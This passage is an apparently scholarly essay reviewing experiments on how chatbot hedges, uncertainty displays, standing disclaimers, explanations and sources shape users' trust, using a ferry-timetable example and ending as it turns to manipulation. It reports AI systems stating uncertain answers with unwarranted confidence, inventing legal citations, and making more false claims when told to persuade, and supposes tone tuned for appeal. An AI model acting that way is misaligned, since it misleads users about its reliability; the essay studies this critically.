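For *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 404 American crowd workers. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer and that a quick search would not settle. They could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong, which meant that always agreeing with the system would be no more accurate than guessing.

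One group saw every answer begin with a plain "Yes" or "No". For two other groups, the researchers replaced that word with a hedge in half of the answers and left the rest of each answer unchanged. One of these groups read first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other read impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. The fourth group never saw the system.

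| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Answered correctly when the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

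The figures in the "No AI" column for agreement show how often people reached the system's answer without having seen it.

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement, willingness to use the system and confidence in its answers, and significantly raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges made no significant difference to any of these. The two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in willingness to use the system, so the results do not prove that first-person hedges prevent more mistakes than impersonal ones. The rows that separate the system's right answers from its wrong ones come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered.

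Those rows still allow a rough estimate of how much overreliance the hedges prevented. When the system was wrong, people who saw no hedges repeated its mistake 67 per cent of the time. People without the system gave the same wrong answers 35 per cent of the time, so the system seems to have added about 32 percentage points of error. First-person hedges removed about 15 of those points, or nearly half.

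Even hedges placed at random improved accuracy, because people could turn to a better source, the internet. People without the system searched the internet for 93 per cent of the questions and did better than those who saw its plain answers, who searched for only 19 per cent. The system was wrong half the time, so almost anything that sent people elsewhere was likely to help. In the first-person group, people reported using their own search for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the plain ones. In a pilot with only six people, Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that "I'm not sure" raised the rate at which people opened the cited source from 30 to 70 per cent.

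The experiment also avoids a problem in the work of Steyvers and colleagues, whose unsure explanations often included reasons for doubt. Here the hedged and plain answers gave the same information about the medical question, so the wording alone must have changed what people did. This supports one part of the charge against chatbots, that wording influences users. But the effect was moderate, and even people who saw first-person hedges repeated about half of the system's mistakes.

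### What sounding unsure costs

First-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change their ratings of its competence and honesty. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers". A company that adds such hedges might protect its users but lose some of them to a rival whose chatbot sounds more confident.

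Impersonal hedges had no such drawback in this experiment, and other work suggests that people can even prefer a system that expresses moderate uncertainty. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a simulated language model whose advice expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced more trust, more satisfaction and better play than low or high uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate.

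The two results are compatible if people dislike repeated admissions of ignorance but like some modesty. A player who hears "It could be this word" still has a suggestion to try, and the game calls for guesses, whereas someone with a medical question wants an answer. But if medium uncertainty earns more trust even when the advice is poor, a company could choose that tone for its appeal, regardless of the model's confidence. The visitor might then see a hedge like "It's probably 9:40" in every timetable answer and trust the chatbot more because it seems careful. Kim and colleagues warn of a similar abuse, in which someone adds hedges to false claims to make them more persuasive.

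A chatbot could also leave out doubtful statements. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, gave 148 people AI-generated answers that contained some false statements. In different versions, the researchers highlighted the doubtful statements, highlighted the sound ones, cut the doubtful ones and marked the gap, or made the doubtful ones vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the AI more when the researchers cut the doubtful statements or made them vaguer than when they left their wording intact, and thought no less of the answers' quality.

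Someone who only half remembered the timetable would follow Grice's rule about evidence by answering "some time after eight", and the vaguer version does the same. The extra trust was reasonable in this experiment because human annotators had identified the false statements and the researchers had checked the vague wording by hand. A chatbot would have to rely on its own signals to decide which statements to make vague, so it would weaken some true statements and leave some false ones unchanged. Those false statements would then look more trustworthy because the chatbot appeared to say only what it knew.

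### Marking doubt within an answer

An answer often contains several claims, and a model's confidence may vary between them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed information about a model's uncertainty makes people more careful. As in Kim and colleagues' study, participants answered difficult medical questions. The 192 participants had help from GPT-4o mini, and half of its answers were wrong. They could open links in the answers or search the web, and the researchers recorded whether they did.

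One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The last group saw each word on a red background, which was darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

Word-by-word marking had the opposite effect to a warning: people agreed with the model 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent without marking. They also became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This may be because a word can have a low probability only because other wordings were possible. In the ferry answer, "leaves" might be dark red because the model could just as well have written "departs". A reader who sees strong colour on a few harmless words may also assume that the rest of the sentence is safe.

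The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links for 31.8 per cent of the questions, compared with 55.7 per cent for those who saw no marking. Their rate of web searches was 24.7 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without leaving the page. People who saw the diagram checked the model's wrong answers more often than its right ones, so it may have helped them choose what to check. They were also less confident in their own final answers.

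None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7 to 65.7 per cent across the four groups. The scores may have been too unreliable to help, because the researchers deliberately used ordinary uncertainty estimates and models are often overconfident in wrong answers. A person who consults such scores instead of a medical website replaces an independent source with more output from the same model.

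The experiment doesn't show that detail itself caused these effects. The groups' displays differed in how they estimated uncertainty as well as in their graphics, and the diagram might have discouraged checking simply because it looked thorough. The displays also used scores and colours, and a sentence such as "I'm sure there is an evening ferry, but not about the time" might have a different effect.

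### Hedges on the right and wrong answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges that appeared only when an AI system had made a mistake. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person sees a pattern and tells the system, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which pieces to place. The person might ask for the pink spiral piece when the system has two that fit the description. The system picks one and reports that it has placed it, but the person cannot see which one.

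The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom saw one version of the system's messages. They asked participants whether they would accept a given move, undo it, ask the system to explain, or give a clearer instruction. The system had chosen the right piece only about 36 per cent of the time.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
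|---|---|---|
| The system's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. With a precise description, they accepted wrong moves 21 points less often, even though the system sounded no less sure. They could compare the description with the instruction, which gave them a reason to accept or reject the move. In the ferry case, a link to the timetable or the name of the sailing season would serve the same purpose.

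The researchers used their knowledge of the right pieces to place the perfect hedges, and hedged about half of the wrong moves. On those moves, acceptance fell from 59 per cent with the description alone to 34 per cent with the hedge. Acceptance of right moves hardly changed. People who saw these hedges judged moves about as well as people who could see the board.

No chatbot can place hedges this way, since a system that knew which answers were wrong could correct them. The researchers therefore tried a rule a real system could follow. They asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the model spread the probability widely. These hedges fell on wrong moves 69 per cent of the time, but about 64 per cent of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well.

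Acceptance of wrong moves that received these hedges fell from 57 to 41 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Acceptance of right moves that were mistakenly hedged fell from 87 to 49 per cent. Acceptance of wrong moves that the rule missed rose from 56 to 62 per cent, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. The researchers did not test the last two changes for significance.

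Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good. Their results point in that direction, since people separated right from wrong moves by 10 points with the model's hedges and by about 21 with the description alone, but the difference was not significant. The evidence is firmer that the model's hedges were worse than the perfect ones, which produced a separation of 37 points.

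A system's hedges can help only if it is unsure at the right times, and training it to match its words to its confidence does not ensure that. GPT-4.1 became much less sure when instructions were vague, but its confidence hardly changed when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, although it made many more mistakes. It often became almost as sure of one of the similar pieces as it had been of the right one. A chatbot that mixes up the timetables of two islands with similar names could likewise give a wrong time and have no doubt to express.

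### Warnings that apply to every answer

Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini show a standing notice along the lines of "AI can make mistakes". The notice is the same whether the chatbot gives a correct ferry time or a wrong one, so users cannot tell from it which answers deserve more doubt.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer of this kind, worded identically on every piece of advice. The 400 participants solved logic problems from the American law-school entrance test and estimated quantities in pictures. Some saw the disclaimer, while others saw advice with its uncertain words highlighted or advice that implied an answer without stating it. According to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three methods reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not help people accept good advice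 and reject bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after a poor decision about whether to rely on the advice.

A survey of 52 people hints at why a notice might fail. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) found that the notice's position and visual emphasis had no significant effect on how much people felt it influenced them, and some respondents took it as a sign that the system was honest.

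If a short notice is too vague to be useful, a fuller explanation might work better. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this in a preregistered experiment on health information with 500 American adults. Most of them read a series of cards, each of which described a risk of language models, gave an example of a conversation about health and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Some sets concentrated on health risks, and some also explained how language models produce such errors. A comparison group of 116 saw no cards. Everyone then read the same five conversations with a chatbot. For the comparison group, the usual notice at the bottom was the only warning.

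The cards reduced average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks reduced it more than general ones. The explanations of how errors arise had no significant effect. The researchers had expected the cards to increase participants' self-rated confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions. It averaged 3.85 among people who had read the cards and 3.97 among those who had not, which was not a significant difference.

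Their comments suggest one explanation. Many wrote that people should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. A smoker who is warned that smoking is dangerous also learns what to do, whereas a user who is warned that chatbots make mistakes still has to decide which answers to check. The ferry visitor could agree with every card and still have no particular reason to doubt 9:40.

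The experiment measured how confident people felt about deciding when to rely on chatbots, not how well they decided. Among people who saw no cards, those who did worst on a two-question test of AI knowledge trusted chatbots most and felt surest about when to rely on them. A loss of confidence among low scorers could therefore be an improvement. In an exploratory analysis, the cards brought the trust and confidence of people who knew less closer to those of people who knew more. Only high scorers felt more confident after reading the cards.

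The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment. They made no difference for emotional companionship, where people still preferred a chatbot. The comparison group also saw the usual notice, so the study measured only the effect of adding the cards, not the effect of the notice itself. The results also don't settle whether such a notice relieves a company of responsibility, which is a moral question.

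### What makes a hedge work

Whether a chatbot says "I'm not sure" or "It's not clear" affects where people think the uncertainty comes from. Kim and colleagues asked the people who had seen hedges why the system expressed uncertainty. Of those who had read first-person hedges, 20.7 per cent mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4 per cent of those who had read impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. On the assurance view, "I'm not sure" withdraws the speaker's guarantee, while "It's not clear" can sound like a competent report on a confused subject. That would help explain why only the first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

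First-person hedges may also have made people warier of unhedged answers. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges seem to have affected mainly the answers that contained them. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7 per cent of unhedged answers and 70.9 per cent of hedged ones, a significant drop. In the first-person group, the drop from 79.5 to 73.4 per cent was not significant. Impersonal wording may therefore suit a chatbot that can identify its doubtful answers, even though first-person wording did better in the experiment as a whole.

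A hedge also has to apply to the claim that the user will act on. Kim and colleagues replaced the "Yes" or "No" that people were looking for with a hedge, so it was hard to miss. A standing notice doesn't refer to any particular claim, and coloured words can draw attention to the wrong part of a sentence. "I'm not sure of the time, so check the timetable at the harbour" would show the visitor which part is doubtful and how to check it. None of these experiments tested a hedge with such an instruction.

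How accurate a hedge needs to be depends partly on how often the system is right. Kim and colleagues' exploratory figures allow a rough calculation. Within the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 15.2 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the system was right. If r is the share of the hedged answers that are right, then

average change in accuracy = 15.2 × (1 − r) − 11.7 × r

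The result is positive only if r is below about 0.57. First-person hedges gained 8.4 points on wrong answers and lost 3.7 on right ones, so the limit for them is about 0.69.

In the example of 100 answers, the model was right on 40 per cent of its low-confidence answers and 90 per cent of the rest. If people reacted as they did in the experiment, impersonal hedges would raise users' accuracy by about 4 points on the questions with low-confidence answers and lower it by about 9 points on the others. Hedging every answer would therefore make users less accurate overall.

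The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. A visitor who doubts a correct ferry time wastes a short walk to the harbour, while one who believes a wrong time spends the night on the island. When checking is easy and a mistake has serious consequences, a hedge can be worthwhile even if the answer is more likely right than wrong.

Frequency is the hardest of these conditions to judge, because the experiments were short. Kim and colleagues' participants saw four hedges in about 20 minutes. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might see hundreds and could learn to ignore them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* doubts that a fixed disclaimer would keep working over a long period. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese, where hedging is common. If hedges are rare and usually right, users might learn to take them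 seriously. Some of Marvin's players did, but they got feedback after every round, which chatbot users seldom get.

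## Whether confident wording is itself a reason to believe

Experiments with hedges leave little doubt that wording affects what users believe and do. Critics of chatbots make the further claim that people who respond to wording are not responding to reasons. A defender of chatbots can answer that a speaker's confidence is often an excellent reason to believe her. Suppose a harbour master gives a ferry's time as "9:40" only after looking it up, and otherwise says "some time after nine, I think". A visitor who believes her more firmly when she sounds sure is using good evidence about the ferry.

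Wixted and Wells (2017) concluded that eyewitnesses who are highly confident when they first identify a suspect are usually right, provided that the police run the line-up properly. Confidence is much weaker evidence if someone else has raised it. If an officer tells a hesitant witness that they clearly picked the right person, the witness may feel sure by the time of the trial without having remembered anything new. Training that rewards a chatbot for sounding sure could similarly raise its expressed confidence without giving it any better grounds for its answers.

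On the assurance view, a trustworthy speaker's word is also a reason to believe, so trust and reasons are not simply opposites. The charge of exploitation therefore needs a narrower claim, that wording changes how firmly users believe an answer even when the wording is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Simple arithmetic shows when the two are related.

### What a plain sentence is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clue supports a conclusion. For a plain answer, the clue is the missing hedge, and

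likelihood ratio = (share of right answers that are plain) / (share of wrong answers that are plain)

A reader starts with the odds that an answer is right, ignoring its wording, and multiplies them by the ratio. In the example, 70 of the 100 answers are right, so the odds start at 70 to 30, a 70 per cent chance. The table shows how likely a plain answer is to be right, depending on how the chatbot hedges.

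| Which answers the chatbot hedges | Plain answers among the 70 right | Plain answers among the 30 wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a plain answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 1 | 70% |
| 5 of the 40 doubtful ones (2 right, 3 wrong) | 68 | 27 | 1.08 | 72% |
| All 40 doubtful ones | 54 | 6 | 3.9 | 90% |
| 40 chosen at random | 42 | 18 | 1 | 70% |

If the chatbot never hedges, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be plain, so belief in a plain answer should stay at 70 per cent. If it hedges all 40 doubtful answers, 54 of the 70 right answers stay plain, but only 6 of the 30 wrong ones do. A right answer is then about 3.9 times as likely to be plain as a wrong one, which raises the odds that a plain answer is right from 70:30 to 9:1. A hedged answer has only a 40 per cent chance of being right. Random hedges would look just as modest to the reader, but right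 and wrong answers would again be equally likely to be plain.

Ordinary chatbots are closest to the first two rows. In the Columbia Journalism Review's test, even if all of ChatGPT's few hedges had been in wrong answers, an unhedged answer would have had about a 36 per cent chance of being right, compared with 33 per cent for answers overall. Although the defender is right about the harbour master, the same argument is mostly wrong for chatbots, at least on short factual questions.

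A newcomer doesn't know which row applies. Suppose they think the chatbot is equally likely to never hedge or to hedge all its doubtful answers. Averaging the two cases gives 62 right and 18 wrong plain answers, so the newcomer should be 77.5 per cent confident in a plain answer. That is too high if the chatbot in fact never hedges, but it isn't unreasonable.

Experience should soon change the newcomer's mind. A chatbot that hedged 40 answers in every 100 would give ten unhedged answers in a row only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so after such a run the newcomer should be nearly certain that it is not hedging at that rate. But the run could mean either that the chatbot states uncertain answers plainly or that it is reliable on those questions and has no uncertainty to express. To tell which, the newcomer has to find out how often the answers are right.

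### When the record is the reason

Wording with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change how probable an answer is, but the answer may already have been probable. Suppose a chatbot answers 97 per cent of timetable questions correctly and words every answer plainly. Someone who knows this has a strong reason to believe it when it says that the last ferry leaves at 9:40. Similarly, a station clock's hands look the same whether it is right or wrong, but passengers who know that it keeps good time are right to rely on it. The charge of exploitation fails for such users because they rely on the chatbot's record of accuracy rather than its wording.

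However, a chatbot's good record gives visitors a reason to believe its answer only if they rely on that record. Suppose two visitors read the same answer and believe it equally firmly. One has compared dozens of the chatbot's answers with printed timetables, while the other just finds the sentence convincing. Even if the chatbot's record is excellent, it gives only the first visitor a reason to believe the answer. That visitor would lose this reason on learning that the chatbot was often wrong about small islands.

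People can also rely on a source's track record for questions it doesn't cover. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose details that the AI model almost always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without the model declined 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent.

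In a later experiment, average confidence was 29.6 without the model and 75.9 with it, although the share of correct answers was lower with the model (10 per cent, compared with 28 per cent without it). When people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the model slightly less often, but those with access to it still had an average confidence of 73.5.

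The participants may have had good experiences with other chatbots. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, got most of the film questions right when the researchers tried them. So the participants' confidence could have come from the real accuracy of different systems on different kinds of question.

### Learning what confidence is worth

People who treat confidence as evidence should revise their view of its value when it misleads them. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

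Each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence. In the table, typical confidence is the midpoint of the figures the researchers generated for right and for wrong answers.

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
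| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

A mathematical model of the participants' choices indicates that they started out expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy, and expecting an AI that reported 50 per cent confidence to be right about 65 per cent of the time. They at first accepted 62 per cent of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but by the last ten trials this had fallen to 19 per cent.

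Many people failed to adapt to the reversed pattern, in which more confident answers were less likely to be correct. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60 per cent of the last 20 trials correctly. With the reversed pattern, 44 per cent of people were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15 per cent with each of the others. The non-learners' judgments ended up almost unrelated to the confidence they saw, which would be the right response to a chatbot whose wording had a likelihood ratio of 1.

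This is good evidence that people treat confidence as a clue they can reassess rather than something they must obey. But confidence was informative enough in all four patterns that a perfect observer could have judged the AI correctly 97 per cent of the time. The experiment did not include an AI that sounded equally sure whether it was right or wrong. It also used percentages that changed from trial to trial, which are easier to compare than sentences.

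Conversations give people more to think about but don't make up for a lack of feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss two-choice reasoning questions with a language model. Depending on the group, the model had argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the earlier conversations. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right went on to persuade people 67 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the model that had always been wrong.

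Without that feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent, which the researchers treat as no difference. People who had only a model's arguments to go by could not tell which kind of model it was. If they had known it was always wrong, they could have chosen the other of the two options. Jones and colleagues also found that trust tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. It did not grow with a helpful model's track record.

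### Confident witnesses who turn out to be wrong

People hold misplaced confidence against human speakers too. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that mistakes damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about them. In one of their experiments, described in Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They at first found the confident witness more credible, but favored the hesitant one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

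In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a valid cue when they have no other information. Once people learn how well a witness's confidence matches the facts, they rely on that instead, and they also consider whether that confidence was justified.

*Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) separated witnesses' accuracy from the quality of their evidence. Participants read about two witnesses who identified the same passenger after a car accident, one confidently and one hesitantly. The participants next learned whether the identification was right, and then how good the witnesses' evidence had been. At each stage they rated both witnesses' credibility from 1 to 6.

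| What participants knew | Confident witness | Hesitant witness |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment:** testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| Both had good evidence: the passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| **Second experiment:** testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Both had weak evidence: they could not see the passenger's face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

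The confident witness who made an understandable mistake was rated higher in the end than the one who made a lucky guess. People seem to take confidence as a claim to have good grounds, much as Grice's rule about evidence would suggest, and to lower their rating of a speaker who turns out to lack them. If the ferry visitor judged the chatbot the same way, learning that it had no timetable would damage its credibility even if the ferry did leave at 9:40.

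This way of judging takes attention. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a study of preschool children, describes an earlier experiment with two witnesses who had each been right once and wrong once. One had been confident both times, the other only when right. Adults later believed the second witness, but adults distracted by another task believed the one who was always confident, as did five- and six-year-olds. Someone who asks about a ferry while choosing a restaurant may be in much the same position as the distracted adults.

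### Why users seldom find out

The people in these experiments learned the truth because a researcher told them. Chatbot users seldom get such clear feedback. If a houseplant dies after its owner follows a chatbot's advice, the cause may be bad advice or bad soil.

Users discover an unrepresentative sample of a chatbot's mistakes. They mostly check answers that already seem odd, or find errors that cause them trouble, so they count a wrong answer as correct if it is plausible and harmless. To learn how reliably a chatbot's confident wording indicates a correct answer, they would also have to remember how sure each answer sounded.

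Even a fair sample can mislead if it is small. Suppose many users each check ten plain answers from a chatbot that is right 70 per cent of the time. By chance, about 15 per cent of the users will find that nine or ten are right, and could easily conclude that the chatbot is right at least 90 per cent of the time. Developers also replace their models often, so what users learn about one version may not apply to the next.

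### Whether people ask for support

Users who can't learn a chatbot's track record can still ask what an answer is based on. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for such requests in two collections of real conversations with chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They examined 489,283 answers, each with the user's next message. In 368,644 of these cases, the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had responded to it. A language model sorted these replies by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it with a question such as "Are you sure?", or challenged it.

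Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 per cent of these replies, which suggests that people do not simply believe whatever a chatbot writes. But the doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged the answer in more than 70 per cent of their replies.

How confidently an answer was worded had little connection with whether users checked it. Users were slightly more likely to check answers that contained uncertain language, with a ratio of checking to accepting about 1.10 times that for other answers. For answers with strongly confident language, the ratio was 0.96 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. These are associations in ordinary conversations, where difficult questions may lead to both more hedging and more doubt, so they don't contradict the experiments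 in which changing a hedge changed what people did.

The data also omit the most trusting users and misclassify some of the most careful ones. Someone who reads "9:40", closes the chat and goes to dinner sends no further message, so Biswas and Lin could not count them. Someone who checks the timetable on another website and then asks the chatbot about restaurants counts as having accepted the answer. The study doesn't record whether the answers were right either, so it can't show whether people checked the ones that most needed checking.

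Asking a chatbot for support also did not guarantee any that the user could inspect. About 31.9 per cent of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The method for detecting appeals to authority was right in about two-thirds of a small sample, and correcting for that reduces the ratio to about 16 to 1. Some chatbots may also have displayed sources that the saved conversations did not preserve.

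### Explanations and sources that only look like support

People don't always examine the support a chatbot offers for its answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources.

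| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both kinds of answer. Sources, as good evidence should, increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

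Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Some said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time if they opened a source and 24.2 per cent of the time if they did not. The links mostly led to accurate pages, but people who opened them still got the question wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

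Three of the wrong answers had explanations that contradicted them. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of these answers, compared with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Some readers evidently noticed the contradictions, but there were only three such answers, so part of the difference may have come from the questions themselves.

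The Brazil explanation is unusual because readers could test it without knowing anything else. Most explanations consist of further claims that the reader has to take on trust. If the chatbot adds that the island runs a late boat in summer, the visitor has a reason to believe the 9:40 time, but has only the chatbot's word for the late boat. Citations can fail in the same way. In 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had submitted legal authorities that an AI system had invented. Those citations would have seemed real to anyone who didn't look them up.

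Factual claims can be highly persuasive even when they are unreliable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), language models argued for political positions in conversations with nearly 77,000 British adults. Telling the models to use facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, fact-checking rated 62 per cent of claims as accurate with this instruction, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions.

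The false claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate. A model that makes more claims may simply make more mistakes.

In a later study by the same group, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People given a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Confident language did not explain why the AI was more persuasive than expert debaters. The AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, though also fewer hedges.

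These models were trying to change political opinions over several minutes, a very different task from answering one question about a ferry. Still, the results count against the idea that sounding sure is all that matters. People may have weighed each claim as a reason or taken a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, and the researchers could not tell which.

Many users take confidence as a sign of good grounds, lower their trust when it proves misplaced, and respond to facts that seem relevant, so it is too strong to say that they believe chatbots without reasons. But they often can't tell whether the grounds exist or the facts are true. The claim is more plausible when a chatbot words all its answers with the same confidence, because any extra belief that the confident wording produces is then unrelated to whether the answer is right.

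### An experiment to separate wording from support

Earlier experiments could not fully establish whether participants were responding to the wording itself or to reasons for belief or doubt. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the explanations that expressed uncertainty often also contained grounds for doubt. In the 2024 experiment on medical questions, the researchers placed the hedges at random but did not tell participants, who could reasonably have assumed that a hedge reflected real uncertainty.

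A better experiment would vary wording and support independently, and would tell people what the wording was worth. Participants could read a chatbot's answers about ferries on islands they don't know, after learning that 70 per cent of the answers are right. Some answers would be plain and others would begin "I'm not sure, but". One group would learn that the hedges mark the 40 doubtful answers in every 100. The other would learn that a computer had placed the hedges at random, and would have to show that they understood this before starting. For answers without any support, the evidence would justify these beliefs:

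| | Hedges mark doubtful answers | Hedges are random |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90% | 70% |
| Hedged answer | 40% | 70% |

People who treat wording as evidence should give probabilities close to these figures. If they knew the hedges were random and still rated plain answers well above hedged ones, the wording would be influencing them without giving them a reason to believe. Paying them more the closer their probabilities came to the truth would encourage them to report what they believed.

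The experiment would also vary what came with the answer. Some participants would see only the answer, others would also see the island's real timetable, and others an equally official-looking timetable for a different island. The real timetable would confirm right answers and contradict wrong ones, so anyone who read it could ignore the hedge. The other island's timetable should not affect belief. If it raised belief as much as the real one did, participants would be responding to the timetable's appearance rather than its content.

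Finally, the researchers could point out which timetables were for the wrong island and ask for the ratings again, as in the witness experiments after the evidence was revealed. Beliefs that had depended on an irrelevant timetable should return to the level that the record and the wording justify. Repeating the experiment with the same sentences attributed to a harbour clerk would show whether people respond more or less to confident wording when they think a person is vouching for it.

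## When influence through trust counts as manipulation

Even if that experiment found that wording influences people without giving them a reason, it wouldn't show that anyone had manipulated them. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview also hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify, but few people would call this manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys the main accounts and gives counterexamples to most of them. Four accounts are worth applying to the ferry answer because they lead to different verdicts on the same sentence. In each case, the model's confidence in the 9:40 time is 0.4, but the visitor reads only that the last ferry leaves at 9:40.

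### Hidden influence

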